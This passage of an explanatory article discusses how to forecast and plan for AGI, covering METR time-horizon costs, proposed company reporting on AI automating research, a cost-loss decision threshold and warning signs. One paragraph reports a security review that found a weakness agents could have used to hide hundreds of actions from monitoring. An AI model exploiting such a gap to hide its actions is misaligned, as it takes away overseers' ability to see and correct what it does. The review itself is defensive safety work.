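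Measuring longer time horizons mainly takes money and time. Getting three successful attempts at each of 20 tasks that take a person a working month would require about 10,000 hours of skilled work, before counting failed attempts. That is four times as much as METR's original study. The November 2026 update added longer tasks, but at the fastest recent pace the longest horizon doubles every three months, so the tasks in any fixed set will soon be too short again.

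Reports from inside AI companies would show whether AI is speeding up its own development. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies track how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, what share of the code they write, how often they make mistakes and which research problems people give them. Staff impressions are a poor substitute for these records, since developers in METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools believed the tools had made them 20% faster when they were 19% slower.

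Companies have reasons not to publish such figures unless others do too, since the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues propose a common format that protects trade secrets, perhaps through an industry agreement. They suggest that planners rethink long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. For that threshold to work, companies would have to agree whether to measure the share by tasks, working hours or pay, because each measure could give a different date for crossing it.

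A higher share of automated work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. If improvements are getting harder to find, companies may need the extra automation just to maintain their pace. The reports would therefore also have to include a measure of results.

Some outside access already exists. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They were checking security rather than measuring automation, but the review suggests that companies can give outsiders access without publishing everything.

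Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that most of these projects will finish too late to help if AGI arrives within the next few years. They still support the projects because building forecasting tools that turn out to be unnecessary is far better than needing them and not having them.

### How accurate a forecast has to be

A planner can often make a good decision without knowing the date. Suppose preparing for AGI costs C and would prevent a loss of L if AGI arrived by a certain year. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the probability p of AGI by that year satisfies

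p > C / L.

If reaching a milestone unprepared would cause a loss 20 times the cost of preparing, any probability above 5% is enough to justify preparing. Forecasters who put the probability at 10% and 60% should then support the same preparations, and more research to settle their disagreement would not change the decision.

The threshold is correct only if C includes all the harms of acting. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can favour large companies over new ones, hinder useful research and divert money from present problems. If these harms raise C to half of L, the threshold becomes 50%, so a forecast of 60% would justify acting and a forecast of 10% would not.

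| Decision | What the planner needs |
|---|---|
| Safety tests before a model's release | A measurement of what the model can do now |
| Training government experts in AI | No date, because the skills are useful on any timeline |
| Emergency plans for early AGI | Whether the chance is above a few percent |
| Expanding unemployment insurance and retraining | Several years' notice of large job losses |
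| Borrowing to build a data centre | Demand over the next few years, to within a year or two |

Some decisions require only a bound on when a milestone will arrive. A government that needs five years to reform unemployment insurance has to know whether large job losses could come sooner than that, but it gains little from knowing whether they are 15 or 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues think it matters little to officials whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That is true for building expertise, which officials should start now in either case, but less true for a programme that takes three years to set up.

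Wide uncertainty isn't a reason to assume that AGI is far off. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* criticises people who respond to a flawed forecast by going back to believing that nothing unusual will happen. A forecast can also be wrong by predicting too late a date, as Cotra's appears to have done.

Planners can also wait for a warning sign, such as AI completing multiweek software projects, if it comes early enough for them to act. On METR's scale, going from two working weeks to a working month takes about one doubling, which is three months at the fastest measured pace and seven at the slowest. That could be enough time for a company to tighten its security, but not for a government to build a retraining system.

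A warning sign is also useless if nobody acts on it. AI has passed professional exams and saturated many tests, but no single result has caused a major change in policy. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses because it is hard to know in advance what a given result will mean. They would instead use the signs to decide when to review a plan. For that to work, officials need to agree beforehand who will carry out the review and how soon.
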